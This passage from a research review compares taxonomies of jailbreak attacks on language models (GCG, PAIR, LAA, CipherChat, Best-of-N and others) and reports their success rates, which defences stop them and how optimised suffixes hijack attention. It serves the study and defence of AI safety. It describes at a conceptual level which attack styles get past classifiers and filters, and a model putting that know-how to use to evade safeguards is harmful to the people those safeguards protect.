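A defender of the taxonomy could reply that Anthropic's remedy left the underlying conflict unresolved. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request when it came inside a role-play prompt, so it may have learned only to recognise the format. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless the taxonomy has an independent way to identify the real cause, its defenders can always say that a failed remedy missed it.

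### Why the cause is uncertain

Wei and colleagues say they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because GPT-4 and Claude were proprietary. They could see that changing an instruction changed the result, but they could not see what the safety data contained or how the models processed the prompt.

The same result can also support more than one explanation. Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives are built into how developers train models, and that a full solution might require teaching human values from pre-training onwards. Qi and colleagues made prefilling less successful by adding a missing kind of example to the safety data, a fix one would expect to work against mismatched generalisation. Prefilling and prefix injection both rely on the model continuing from a compliant opening. Prefix injection may therefore exploit a gap in the data as well as a conflict between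 objectives, though the prompt also has to get the model to write the opening.

Causes can also differ between models, and a single label for Base64 hides that difference. Base64 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model couldn't follow it, while GPT-4 could follow it and still refused about two-thirds of the requests.

Retraining can stop an attack from working without removing the weakness behind it, if the model learns to refuse the attack's familiar format. Maple and colleagues suggest that some systems in their benchmark may have refused prompts because the prompts looked like jailbreaks, regardless of what was requested. This could explain why three systems gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not, although the systems may also have misunderstood the prompts or the judges may have made mistakes.

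A weakness label is best treated as a hypothesis about why an attack works on a particular version of a model. It helps researchers choose which defence to try and which other attacks to test afterwards. The label should come with its evidence, and an experiment that removes the supposed cause is stronger evidence than a resemblance between prompts.

### Does "lack of robustness" explain optimised suffixes?

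A model lacks robustness if a small change in its input can greatly change its behaviour. A GCG suffix is such a change, so the label mostly restates what needs explaining. It doesn't predict which suffixes will work on many requests or what would stop them. Peláez-González and colleagues attribute the weakness to too few training examples in some regions of the harmful domain, but they don't show that suffixes succeed in those regions and fail elsewhere.

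The best answer comes from Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), who looked for the mechanism inside the model in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. When they stopped the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply from drawing information from the suffix, nearly all the successful GCG attacks they tested failed. Most suffixes also usually failed when the researchers had already started the reply with a compliant opening, so a suffix does more than produce that opening.

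At these tokens, a successful suffix supplies an unusually large share of the information, and the harmful request has much less influence than normal. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Suffixes that hijacked more strongly tended to work on more requests (correlation 0.55). Weakening the effect reduced GCG's success rate from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

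This is a real explanation because it predicts which suffixes will be strong and identifies something a defender can change. It also casts doubt on existing labels, because a suffix that drowns out the request sounds much like the distraction Zhou and colleagues describe, yet they don't list limited attention among the weaknesses GCG exploits.

The explanation is limited because most of the analysis used one small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and GCG was the only optimised attack studied. It also shows how a suffix works but not why training left the model open to it, a question that the term "lack of robustness" fairly describes but doesn't answer.

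## Where does an attack go when it fits several families?

The adaptive attacks of Andriushchenko and colleagues (LAA) combine a human-written template with a suffix that a program finds by random search. The template makes LAA human-designed, and the suffix makes it optimisation-based. Both labels are correct because they describe different things, who wrote the text and how a program searched.

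MetaCipher, by Chen and colleagues, is also a hybrid. It sends requests in cipher, which makes it an encoding attack. It is optimisation-based too, because it chooses the cipher by reinforcement learning, which favours choices that have earned rewards before.

| Criterion | LAA | MetaCipher |
|---|---|---|
| Search procedure | Random search that keeps improvements: optimisation-based | Reinforcement learning: optimisation-based |
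| Form of the finished prompt | Readable template plus a string of tokens: not an encoding attack | Cipher text: encoding attack |
| Feedback signal | Token probabilities: a leaked-signal attack only if the provider meant to hide them | Judge's verdict: not a leaked-signal attack |
| Weakness exploited | Conflicting instructions and a rare kind of suffix: partly a long-tail attack | Thin safety training on ciphers: long-tail attack |
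| Independence of attempts | Each suffix builds on an earlier one: not sampling-based | Earlier results affect the next choice: not sampling-based |

MetaCipher and LAA are hybrids for different reasons. MetaCipher has one search procedure and one form of prompt, and it seems to belong to two families only because those families are defined by different criteria. LAA is a mixture even under a single criterion because its finished prompt contains two techniques. Using one criterion throughout a taxonomy therefore makes MetaCipher easy to place but leaves open where LAA belongs.

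### Seven attacks in five taxonomies

The table below compares how five taxonomies classify seven attacks. Entries marked "inferred" follow from a taxonomy's definitions, and the others come directly from the source. The whole MLCommons column is inferred because Maple and colleagues keep the names of their benchmark's attacks secret so that developers can't tune their models to those attacks.

| Attack | *EasyJailbreak* | Yi and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | MLCommons (Maple and colleagues) |
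|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Prompt optimisation | Gradient-based | Feedback-based | Logprobe-based | Perturbation (inferred) |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Prompt optimisation | Prompt rewriting | Heuristic-based | Logprobe-based | Overt carriers (inferred) |
| PAIR | Prompt optimisation | Generation by a language model | Feedback-based | LLM-based | Varies with the prompt (inferred) |
| GPTFuzzer | Prompt optimisation | Prompt rewriting | Heuristic-based | Template-based | Overt carriers (inferred) |
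| CipherChat | Long-tail encoding | Prompt rewriting | Obfuscation-based (inferred) | Flaw-based | Encoding abuse (inferred) |
| Best-of-N | Long-tail encoding (inferred) | Prompt rewriting (inferred) | Obfuscation-based (inferred) | Shuffle-based | Perturbation (inferred) |
| Generation exploitation | No category (inferred) | Logits-based (inferred) | Generation-parameter-based | Out of scope (inferred) | Out of scope (inferred) |

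The taxonomies differ most on PAIR. *EasyJailbreak* and Chu and colleagues classify it by its feedback loop, while Yi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues classify it by the tool that writes the prompts. The MLCommons taxonomy classifies prompts by their content, so PAIR's prompts can fall into different families. One might give the model a role, and the next might hide the request in a harmless context.

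AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer share a category in every column except that of Xu and colleagues, who name AutoDAN's type after its signal, the token probabilities, and GPTFuzzer's type after its starting material. Both attacks start from templates that people wrote, so they would have shared a type there too if both had been classified by starting material.

The entries for Best-of-N are the least certain. It could also fit the heuristic-based type in Chu and colleagues' taxonomy, because their definition of that type mentions random search. None of the five taxonomies has a family for sampling, so the only basis for classifying Best-of-N is its scrambled text, even though much of its success comes from repeated random draws.

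The disagreement over generation exploitation is about what counts as a jailbreak, because this attack leaves the prompt alone.

CipherChat causes the least trouble. Most of the taxonomies put it with other encoded requests, although they use different names for the group.

Mixed criteria are common beyond these five schemes. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) collected 1,488 categories from 44 taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for prompt injection and jailbreaks. They matched 779 to at least one way of constructing an attack's text. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, how the text reached the model or how a program found it.

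### The dominant-mechanism rule

Xu and colleagues classify an attack that could fit several types by its dominant mechanism. They put LAA in the logprobe-based type, together with GCG, because token probabilities guide its search. They also note in a separate granularity column that LAA works on both tokens and whole prompts.

The rule gives each of the 34 attacks exactly one type, so the attacks are easy to count. A scheme with overlapping types would need another way to avoid counting the same attack twice.

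The rule's weakness is that it gives no way to tell which mechanism is dominant. One could remove each part of an attack and measure how far the success rate falls. Suppose a template works for 30% of requests on its own, a suffix works for 5%, and the two together work for 90%. Removing the template lowers the success rate by 85 percentage points, and removing the suffix lowers it by 60. The template matters more, but most of the success comes from combining the two, which a single label would not show.

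Wei and colleagues, for example, combined Base64, refusal suppression and prefix injection in one attack. Base64 was the strongest part on GPT-4, but the combination worked much more often than Base64 alone, so it is hard to attribute most of the attack's success to Base64. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't follow Base64, another part would probably have been the strongest.

The family that best fits LAA can also differ between models. Chu and colleagues suggest that LAA transfers well because of its templates. If so, "logprobe-based" describes the less important part of the attack when the prompt is used on a new model.

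Classifying an attack by its dominant mechanism is good enough for organising a survey. But if a developer will use the label to choose a defence, the label needs support from an experiment that removes each part of the attack in turn.

### How the MLCommons taxonomy gives each prompt one place

In version 0.5 of its benchmark, MLCommons described jailbreaks under three headings: template-based, encoding-based and optimisation-based. Its February 2026 taxonomy has no optimisation family. It presented this taxonomy as groundwork for later tests, not as a benchmark release.

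Maple and colleagues designed it to meet six requirements:

- It covers only what an attacker can do with a single prompt, so that any failure can be traced to the prompt.
- Its top level separates attacks by how they get past safeguards. Grouping them by the harm they cause would put ciphers and misspellings together and hide which defence had failed.
- Each prompt belongs to exactly one leaf, the lowest level of the tree. A prompt in several leaves would make the benchmark's coverage look better than it is.
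- Each branching point uses one criterion. A branch that divided attacks by intent, format and strategy all at once would leave new attacks with several possible places.
- Each category contains prompts that people can actually run. A category such as "indirect reasoning abuse" is too abstract to test.
- The taxonomy covers the main ways of getting past safeguards, so that a model can't score well just by resisting one familiar style.

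Maple and colleagues checked eight earlier frameworks against these six requirements and found that none met more than three, while they judged that their own met all six. This is unsurprising, because they chose the requirements to suit a benchmark and most of the earlier frameworks had other purposes. For example, a taxonomy that deliberately allows several labels per attack would fail the one-leaf requirement however well it worked.

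Every division in the tree is based on how an attacker manipulates a single prompt to make the model break its safety rules. The tree has four families, each with two categories.

| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording but keeps the meaning | Plain perturbations; perturbations meant to transfer to other prompts or models |
| Encoding abuse | Changes how the text represents the request | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
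| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to ignore its rules or take on a role | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | Arranges safe and unsafe parts within the prompt | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly |

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each written character, includes invisible and lookalike characters that an attacker can use to disguise a word. A wrapper puts the request inside a structured format, such as a data format that programs use.

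According to Maple and colleagues, the eight categories contain seventeen leaves, and MLCommons documents the categories and placement rules in its February paper and a public repository. The perturbation family has four leaves. Two are for plain perturbations, which are either character edits or local rewording. The other two are for perturbations meant to transfer, which are either adversarial triggers (reusable pieces of text found by search) or paraphrases that work across many requests.

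Maple and colleagues drafted the tree from existing knowledge and tried to place attacks from published papers and security reports in it. When an attack fitted two leaves or none, they first tightened the definitions and changed the tree only if that failed. They stopped when every attack in their collection had exactly one leaf and the tree needed no more splits or merges. They plan to add new leaves without moving old attacks, so results from different years remain comparable.

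### Searched-for suffixes and mixtures

When an attacker finds a suffix by search, the MLCommons taxonomy classifies the suffix by its text. A GCG suffix fits the definition of an adversarial trigger because the attacker adds it to a request without changing the request's meaning. By the same approach, MetaCipher belongs to encoding abuse because its prompts are in cipher, even though it uses reinforcement learning.

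Classifying attacks by the prompts they produce is useful for a benchmark, which may have a file of prompts and no record of how anyone found them. But a defender can't tell from the label whether the attacker needed gradients, token probabilities or thousands of queries. Those details matter to a company deciding whether to limit queries or stop returning probabilities.

Maple and colleagues say that a prompt's category should depend only on what someone can observe in the prompt, but their taxonomy doesn't apply this rule consistently. It defines plain perturbations as edits made by hand for one prompt, and transferable ones as the products of automated rewriting or long testing campaigns. If a person and a program made the same spelling change to a prompt, the two identical results could belong in different categories.

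Best-of-N has a clear family, but it falls between these category definitions. A program makes its edits, so they aren't plain perturbations in the strict sense. They aren't designed for reuse either, and even the successful ones usually fail when sent again.

Search also appears in the composition and ordering family, where Maple and colleagues list programs that repeatedly refine a prompt's structure. This may make sense if the search mainly changes how the parts fit together, but optimisation is still a criterion to some extent. Damianakis and Psounis likewise list search method among the extra criteria mixed into the MLCommons scheme.

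The paper also excludes multilingual attacks from its scope, even though the sixth requirement mentions translation as a type of attack that a taxonomy should cover. A request in Zulu therefore has no place in the current version, although many other taxonomies would group it with requests written in cipher.

Maple and colleagues classify a prompt that mixes techniques by its dominant one, much as Xu and colleagues do. If no technique clearly dominates, they leave the prompt out until a later version. The composition and ordering category covers attacks that work through the arrangement of a prompt's parts, so it isn't a catch-all for mixed prompts. An LAA prompt would count as an overt carrier if its template were the dominant technique and as a perturbation if its suffix were. If the two mattered about equally, the prompt would be left out.

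This exclusion makes the one-leaf requirement easier to satisfy, so finding one leaf for every remaining prompt is weak evidence that attacks naturally divide into seventeen groups.

*SoK: PIAtlas* suggests that mixed attacks are common, though its figures concern prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks using six classes, and only 38.3% had a single class. Nearly every template has the class for giving the model an instruction, so this figure understates the share of simple attacks. The 23% with three or more classes is a better measure of mixing, since almost all of these templates combine the instruction with at least two other techniques.

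Attackers facing live defences mixed techniques more often. Damianakis and Psounis also labelled 4,000 templates from a competition in which people tried to manipulate a simulated email assistant. In that sample, 76% imitated a trusted source and 69% disguised their text, so at least 45% did both. Most entries failed, and many mixtures may still have had a dominant technique. But a benchmark that leaves out difficult mixtures will probably miss a larger share of a persistent attacker's attempts than of the attacks in published collections.

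The February methodology assigns each prompt to a leaf, while the later benchmark assigns each attack to one. This makes little difference for CipherChat, because its prompts all look alike. PAIR's prompts could belong to several leaves, so assigning the attack to a single leaf requires deciding what its prompts usually look like.

The category an attack is assigned to can affect a study's results. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks to cover eight categories, so moving one attack could noticeably change a category's score. When an attack produced an invalid prompt, they replaced that prompt with one from another attack in the same category. This is reasonable only if attacks in a category are similar enough to stand in for each other.

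### Faceted classification

A faceted classification labels each attack on several independent criteria, so an attack does not have to be placed in a single family. Hong and colleagues use one, so a translation attack can have two labels in their scheme. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the scheme's criteria as access, technique and vulnerability.

MetaCipher is easy to classify this way, as the first table in this section shows. It is optimisation-based by search procedure and encoding-based by form, so it gets both labels. Someone interested in query limits will find it among the attacks that search, and someone building a filter will find it among the attacks that use ciphers.

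Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, use a small version of this idea. They built a system in which AI agents turn papers about jailbreaks into working code, and they classified the 30 attacks that it reproduced on two criteria. One is the search strategy, which has four values:

- a single pass that produces one prompt
- random sampling of several candidates
- a search that adapts without querying the target
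- a search that uses the target's responses

The other criterion is the carrier, meaning how the prompt presents the request. The attacker can reword it, put it in a story or role, put it in a formal structure such as code, or disguise it so that the model has to reconstruct it. The fifth value, "multi-strategy", covers attacks that combine several methods.

By these definitions, CipherChat and MetaCipher share a carrier, because both disguise the request. They differ in search strategy, because CipherChat makes a single pass and MetaCipher learns from the target's responses. Labeling both carrier and search strategy describes their relationship better than any column in the comparison of five taxonomies. It also gives Best-of-N an accurate label for its sampling, which none of those taxonomies has.

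LAA remains hard to classify because it mixes two techniques that fall under the same criterion. It fits poorly in the "multi-strategy" group, which Fang and colleagues define as attacks whose core algorithm chooses or combines methods, because people decided on LAA's combination in advance. Their definition also brings search into a criterion that is supposed to be about packaging. Using facets to separate overlapping criteria therefore doesn't automatically settle where to put an attack that mixes techniques within one criterion.

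One answer is to let an attack have several values on the same criterion. Damianakis and Psounis do this by labelling pieces of text instead of whole attacks. They consider six things an attacker can change without changing the request: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how readable the text is to a filter, the reason given for complying, the imagined situation, and the form of the response. Each label applies to the shortest piece of text that changes one of these.

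For example, one of their templates puts a message that claims to come from the user inside a tag that looks like a system notice. They label the claim as social engineering and the tag as imitation of a trusted source. LAA could be labelled in the same way. Its suffix would usually count as obfuscation, because Damianakis and Psounis put meaningless optimised strings in that category, and its template would get labels for any role or rules it contains. This would extend their method, because their taxonomy covers jailbreak techniques only when these also occur in prompt injection.

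The taxonomy leaves out search method, delivery and the attacker's goal. The accompanying database still records whether a person or an algorithm wrote each attack and how it was delivered, so a reader can use those properties without mixing them into the classes.

Facets can also reveal gaps in a set of tests. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* arranges attacks in a grid of four targets and six techniques, based on a taxonomy with 507 leaves. Of these leaves, 401 contain attacks from published studies and 106 come from reasoning about possible threats. An empty cell means a benchmark has no tests for that combination of target and technique, though some cells may be empty because the combination makes little sense in practice.

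The main disadvantage of facets is that combinations multiply quickly. Eight criteria with three values each would give 3^8 = 6,561 combinations. Even the two criteria that Fang and colleagues use give 20 combinations for 30 attacks, an average of 1.5 attacks each. A success rate for one combination would often describe a single attack.

Researchers can get larger groups by sorting attacks on one criterion at a time, but the criteria may be correlated. If most attacks that search also use role-play, a high success rate for them might be due to the role-play. To separate the two effects, researchers would need attacks that search without role-play and attacks that use role-play without searching.

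Maple and colleagues considered using several independent dimensions but chose a single tree because it made placing prompts and reporting results simpler. That is sensible for a benchmark that publishes one score per category, but separate dimensions work better for a reference list of attacks. A researcher who has recorded the access an attack requires, its search procedure and its form can use any of the three as a table heading, but can't work out the other two from the heading alone.

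Xu and colleagues already come close to this arrangement, because they list properties next to each attack's type, and those properties include most of the information that the dominant-mechanism rule leaves out.

### Do annotators agree on the labels?

A rule that assigns each attack to one leaf is only useful if different people choose the same leaf. Maple and colleagues give this consistency as one of the main reasons for the one-leaf requirement. For the later benchmark, they had nine people judge whether 40 model responses were unsafe, and their agreement was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. The paper gives no figure for agreement on which leaf an attack belongs to.

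The same nine people agreed less when they judged the components of that verdict. Agreement was 0.54 on whether a response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave useful help. Judging responses is a different task from classifying attacks, but the result suggests that faceted schemes, which replace one judgement with several more specific ones, may not make people more consistent.

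Damianakis and Psounis did measure agreement on attack labels. A language model labelled the templates and quoted the words that justified each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. They compared the two sets with a micro-averaged F1 score, which pools the labels from all templates:

F1 = 2 × shared labels / (labels from the model + labels from the person)

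If the model gave 10 labels, the person gave 12 and they had 9 in common, the score would be 18/22, or 0.82. The actual score was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 more specific techniques. When the model labelled 64 templates twice, its two sets of labels scored 0.99 for classes and 0.97 for techniques.

These scores are high, especially for a scheme that allows several labels. However, some of the agreement was easy to reach because nearly every template gets the label for giving an instruction. The human annotator had also helped design the taxonomy, so the test shows that a language model can apply the definitions much as one of their designers does. Two outsiders might still interpret them differently.

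The most useful test of whether to give each attack one label or several would have people who designed neither scheme label the same attacks under both. The test should include mixtures such as LAA, because leaving out the attacks that are hardest to place would make a one-label rule look more reliable than it is.

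## Do attacks in the same family behave alike when tested?

A family label is useful to a developer if it predicts how often a new attack will succeed, what resources it will need, whether its prompts will work on other models and which defences will stop it. For that, attacks in the same family must behave more like each other than like attacks in other families. Published tests only partly show that they do. Family sometimes predicts success, but a narrower property, such as whether an attack starts from a known jailbreak prompt, can predict it better.

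### Success and defences across 17 attacks

Chu and colleagues ran 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. They allowed up to 50 revisions per question for attacks that revise their prompts, and 500 search steps for GCG and COLD. GPT-4-Turbo judged the replies. They also asked every question without an attack, which worked 42% of the time on average.

The table shows the range of attack success rates (ASR) within each type. The undefended figures cover only the five open models, because five of the attacks ran only on those. Each attack's defended figure is an average over all the models it ran on. Prompt-Guard is a small classifier from Meta that screens prompts.

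| Type | Attacks | ASR on open models, no defence | ASR with Prompt-Guard | ASR with all eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 3 | 35–41% | 0% | 0% |
| Obfuscation-based | 4 | 6–52% | 16–57% | 2–36% |
| Heuristic-based | 3 | 53–85% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Feedback-based | 4 | 45–57% | 12–59% | 2–19% |
| Fine-tuning-based | 2 | 34–39% | 0–29% | 0–4% |
| Generation-parameter-based | 1 | 68% | Not reported | Not reported |

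The types do predict success in this study. Differences between types account for about 73% of the variation in the attacks' success rates without defenses. Some of that would appear by chance, since even random groups have different averages. If n attacks were sorted into k groups at random, the expected share would be (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 5/16, or 31%, here.

Two features of the study may exaggerate the difference between types. Chu and colleagues revised their types during the project, so early results may have influenced how they grouped the attacks. Generation exploitation, the only attack of its type, counted as successful if any of 50 decoding settings worked, while the other attacks got one response per prompt.

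Obfuscation-based attacks vary the most. DrAttack, which replaces words with harmless-looking synonyms, had an ASR of 52% on the open models, while Base64, Zulu and a combined attack had 13% or less. The Zulu attack worked on 79% of questions to GPT-3.5 and 1% of those to PaLM 2. Chu and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in how well models read unusual text, which matter less for DrAttack because its prompts are in ordinary English.

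The heuristic-based attacks succeeded most often without a defence, but Prompt-Guard stopped nearly all of them. LAA's success rate fell from 87% to 0%, AutoDAN's from 70% to 0% and GPTFuzzer's from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's fell only from 64% to 56%. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks starting from a fixed set of jailbreak prompts produce similar prompts, which a classifier can learn to recognise.

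Whether an attack starts from an existing jailbreak prompt predicts whether Prompt-Guard stops it better than the attack's type does. Prompt-Guard also stopped the three human-written prompts and MasterKey, which belong to other types but rely on known jailbreak prompts. AdvPrompter is the same type as MasterKey but doesn't need a known jailbreak prompt, and it kept an ASR of 29%. The result may not hold for a new template, because Prompt-Guard might not recognise it.

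The attacks group differently under another defence, a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as improbable. The filter reduced GCG's ASR from 57% to 9% and Zulu's from 30% to 4%, and had no measurable effect on any other attack. GCG is the same type of attack as PAIR and TAP, but the filter responds to the form of the finished prompt, and GCG's gibberish suffix makes its prompts more like requests in a rare language.

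The ranking of attacks can also change with the topic of the request. On Llama 3.1, LAA had the highest ASR on most topics but did worse than Zulu on questions about terrorism. Chu and colleagues suggest that this is because LAA's prompts still contain the original English question, which may trigger stronger safeguards on the most serious topics.

### Success, cost and transfer in a second taxonomy

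Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using harmful requests from HarmBench. They also measured how many tokens each attack used on Llama-3-8B and tested whether prompts written for one set of models worked on three others.

Only four of their seven types have more than one attack in the test. Besides attacks already described, these four types include Flip, which reorders the text of a request, and MultiJail, which translates it. ReNeLLM and CodeAttacker present the request as an ordinary task such as completing code.

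| Type | Attacks tested | Average ASR | Tokens used per request | ASR after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy-based | ReNeLLM, CodeAttacker, persuasive prompts, DrAttack | 26–67% | 889–13,790 | 11–36% |
| LLM-based | PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo | 40–50% | 57,205–74,162 | 28–30% |
| Shuffle-based | Best-of-N, Flip | 18–42% | 2,406–28,781 | 4–23% |
| Flaw-based | CipherChat, MultiJail | 27–30% | 1,827–3,890 | 4–19% |
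| All seven types | 13 attacks | 18–67% | 889–444,005 | 4–43% |

These types barely predict success. Differences between types account for 56% of the variation in average ASR, by the same calculation as before, but random groups of these sizes would account for 50%. The strategy-based attacks alone cover most of the ASR range in the whole test. The test includes too few attacks to rule out a real difference between types, but it gives little evidence of one.

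Attacks with similar average ASRs can also perform very differently on individual models, so a developer who tests one may learn little about the other. CipherChat and MultiJail have average ASRs of 27% and 30%. Yet on GPT-3.5, MultiJail succeeded 68.5% of the time and CipherChat 9.5%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CipherChat did better, at 42.5% compared with 17%.

For some attacks, the average describes no model at all. LAA had an ASR of at least 91% on six models and at most 5% on the other four. Xu and colleagues measure this unevenness with a concentration index. If α_i is an attack's ASR on model i, the index is

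Σ_i (α_i / Σ_j α_j)²

With ten models, the index is 0.10 for an attack that works equally well on all of them and 1 for an attack that works on only one. LAA scores 0.16 and the multi-turn attack ActorBreaker scores 0.11, although their average attack success rates differ by only about four percentage points.

Token use depends more on the search procedure than on the type of attack. The five attacks that need no repeated feedback from the target used 889 to 13,790 tokens per request, while the eight that need it used 5,682 to 444,005. Flip and Best-of-N are both shuffle-based, but Best-of-N used twelve times as many tokens because it keeps trying new changes, while Flip makes only one.

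The two LLM-based attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, are fairly similar on all three measures in the table. Both have a language model write fluent prompts and use feedback to improve them. But they differed in stability, which Xu and colleagues measured by generating ten prompts for each of 12 questions and calculating how much the results varied. PAIR scored 0.31 and AutoDAN-Turbo 0.12, where lower means more consistent. The strategy-based attacks ranged from 0.06 to 0.44. An attack that fails every time is also perfectly consistent, so a low score is not always good for the attacker.

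Transfer figures depend partly on which models the attacker wrote the prompts for. On average, PAIR's prompts worked 1.34 times as well on the new models as on the original ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts written against a well-defended model can succeed more easily on a weaker one.

The defence results partly agree with those of Chu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues tested five defences on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and reported the share of an attack's success that each defence removed. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, removed at least 95% for both LAA and GPTFuzzer, which start from jailbreak templates but belong to different types in this taxonomy. It removed at most 31% for PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. But it also removed more than 90% for Best-of-N, Flip and CodeAttacker, so templates can't fully explain the difference. In Chu and colleagues' tests, a classifier of the same name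 had a much smaller effect on LAA, lowering its ASR from 87% to 50%.

Attacks of the same type can also need different defences. CipherChat and MultiJail are both flaw-based attacks, but Hidden State Guard, which examines the model's internal activity before it replies, worked much better against CipherChat. It stopped every CipherChat attack that had otherwise succeeded on Mistral and Llama, but reduced MultiJail's success rate by only 20% on Mistral and 49% on Llama.

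### The resilience gap

In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues measure the effect of the attacks by what they call the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate for plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

A positive gap means the attacks made the model less safe. Across the eight models, the unsafe rate was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. These figures cover eleven of the twelve attacks because the judge couldn't reliably assess replies to the other one.

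A hazard can have a below-average unsafe rate under attack and still have a large gap between that rate and the rate for plain requests. For violent crime, the rate under attack was 16.67%, slightly below average. But only three of the 192 replies to the plain requests were unsafe, so the gap was 15.11 percentage points, the largest of any hazard. For sexual content, the unsafe rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67% under attack.

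The average gap also differed by model size. It was about 21 points for the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger models. Results for attack categories pool all eight models, so they may mostly reflect how the three smaller ones responded.

Role-play and template attacks had the highest unsafe rate, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas at 32.8%. Encoding and Unicode tricks, direct overrides and both perturbation categories had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the rate for plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that giving the model a plausible frame or a structured format works better than changing how the request looks. They add that encoding may have had a low rate because some models couldn't decode the prompts.

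These results give little support to the taxonomy's broader families. One family includes role-play and direct overrides, and another includes wrappers and encoding tricks. Each contains one of the two most successful categories and one of the weaker ones. The two perturbation categories did behave alike, but both had low success rates.

Even the category scores may depend on which attacks were tested. Eleven attacks cover seven reported categories, an average of 1.6 each, and variation within a category can't be measured if it has only one attack. The high score for role-play could come from one well-chosen template. Maple and colleagues tuned every attack before the benchmark by trying its documented settings on three models and keeping the most successful. This avoids testing attacks with poor settings, but one of those three models was also in the benchmark.

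Errors by the automated judge add uncertainty. When checked against human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of responses even if every one were safe, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The human-labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most of the others.

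As a result, no one can use the published error rates to correct the category scores. The judge may also make more mistakes on wrappers and role-play, because these attacks often produce replies in unusual formats. The human-labelled set contained no examples of two of the attacks, so the judge's accuracy on those is unknown. The 20-point lead for role-play and wrappers is large enough to deserve attention, but its exact size is uncertain.

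### Do different attacks use the same features inside the model?

Attacks with different success rates could still work the same way. If they do, a developer might be able to detect or block many of them with one change to the model.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for such common features. They built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Each probe used the activity at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed.

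When the test prompts came from the same attacks as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks, left each one out of training in turn, and tested the probes on it. On four of the models, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. On Ministral-8B, which had little safety training, it stayed between 74% and 79%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks mostly rely on different features.

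That conclusion is reasonable for individual attacks, but the experiment doesn't test families. When the researchers left out one attack, its closest relatives may have stayed in the training set. To test families, researchers could train a probe on one attack, then compare its accuracy on other attacks from the same family with its accuracy on attacks from different families. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a probe could correctly rank a new attack's prompts from least to most likely to succeed but set the threshold for success too high or too low.

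However, Kirch and colleagues count earlier work by Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky among several papers suggesting that different types of attack share features. They report that the three researchers looked for linear directions in a model's activity that correspond to jailbreak techniques, and had limited success in using them to control the model.

The two results could both be right, because a shared feature can influence a model without predicting the success of every attack. Kirch and colleagues' steering experiment gives this some support. They used probes trained on many attacks to change the models' internal activity, then sent 100 harmful requests with no attack added. With the most effective kind of probe, the models complied with 41% of the requests, compared with 21% without any change. Probes that had learned only features specific to particular attacks would probably not have had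 such a large effect on these requests.

A 2026 study by Xu and colleagues also gives evidence for both sides. Successful prompts from different attacks formed separate clusters in an early layer of the model, but in a deep layer all the jailbreak prompts moved to a region away from harmless prompts. Attacks may therefore start differently and have a similar effect later. But the model could also separate these prompts from harmless ones because they are harmful or strangely worded. The region would be evidence of a shared cause of success only if it also separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

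Pan and colleagues linked certain features, such as an idealised character, to success in all their families. People can see these features by reading the prompt. Two prompts can share a visible feature and still affect a model's internal activity differently, so this finding is compatible with that of Kirch and colleagues. Pan and colleagues studied only templates, so their result doesn't cover gibberish suffixes like those from GCG.

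### What a fair comparison needs

The same attack can perform very differently in two studies. DrAttack had an attack success rate of 80% on GPT-3.5 in tests by Chu and colleagues, but 26.5% in tests by Xu and colleagues.

A fair test has to use the same models, requests and judge for every attack. It should also check the judge's accuracy separately for each family, since a judge that misreads ciphers would make encoding attacks look weaker or stronger than they are.

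Attacks can also be compared fairly only if they get the same number of tries. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September 2026) shows that extra tries help even without an attack. Plain harmful requests succeeded on the open model Vicuna 58% of the time with up to five tries each, and 98% with up to 80. Averaged over six models, the rate rose from 23% to 37%.

The paper handles this by giving every attack in a group the same number of queries to the target. If an attack has several variants, they share the budget. The ASR is then

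ASR = (1/|D|) Σ_d max_{n,v} I(Q_{d,n,v})

where D is the set of requests and I is 1 if attempt n with variant v succeeds on request d, and 0 otherwise. A request counts as jailbroken if any attempt works. This is fairer than mixing definitions. An attack that succeeds once in five tries on every request would score 20% if one averaged over attempts and 100% under this formula.

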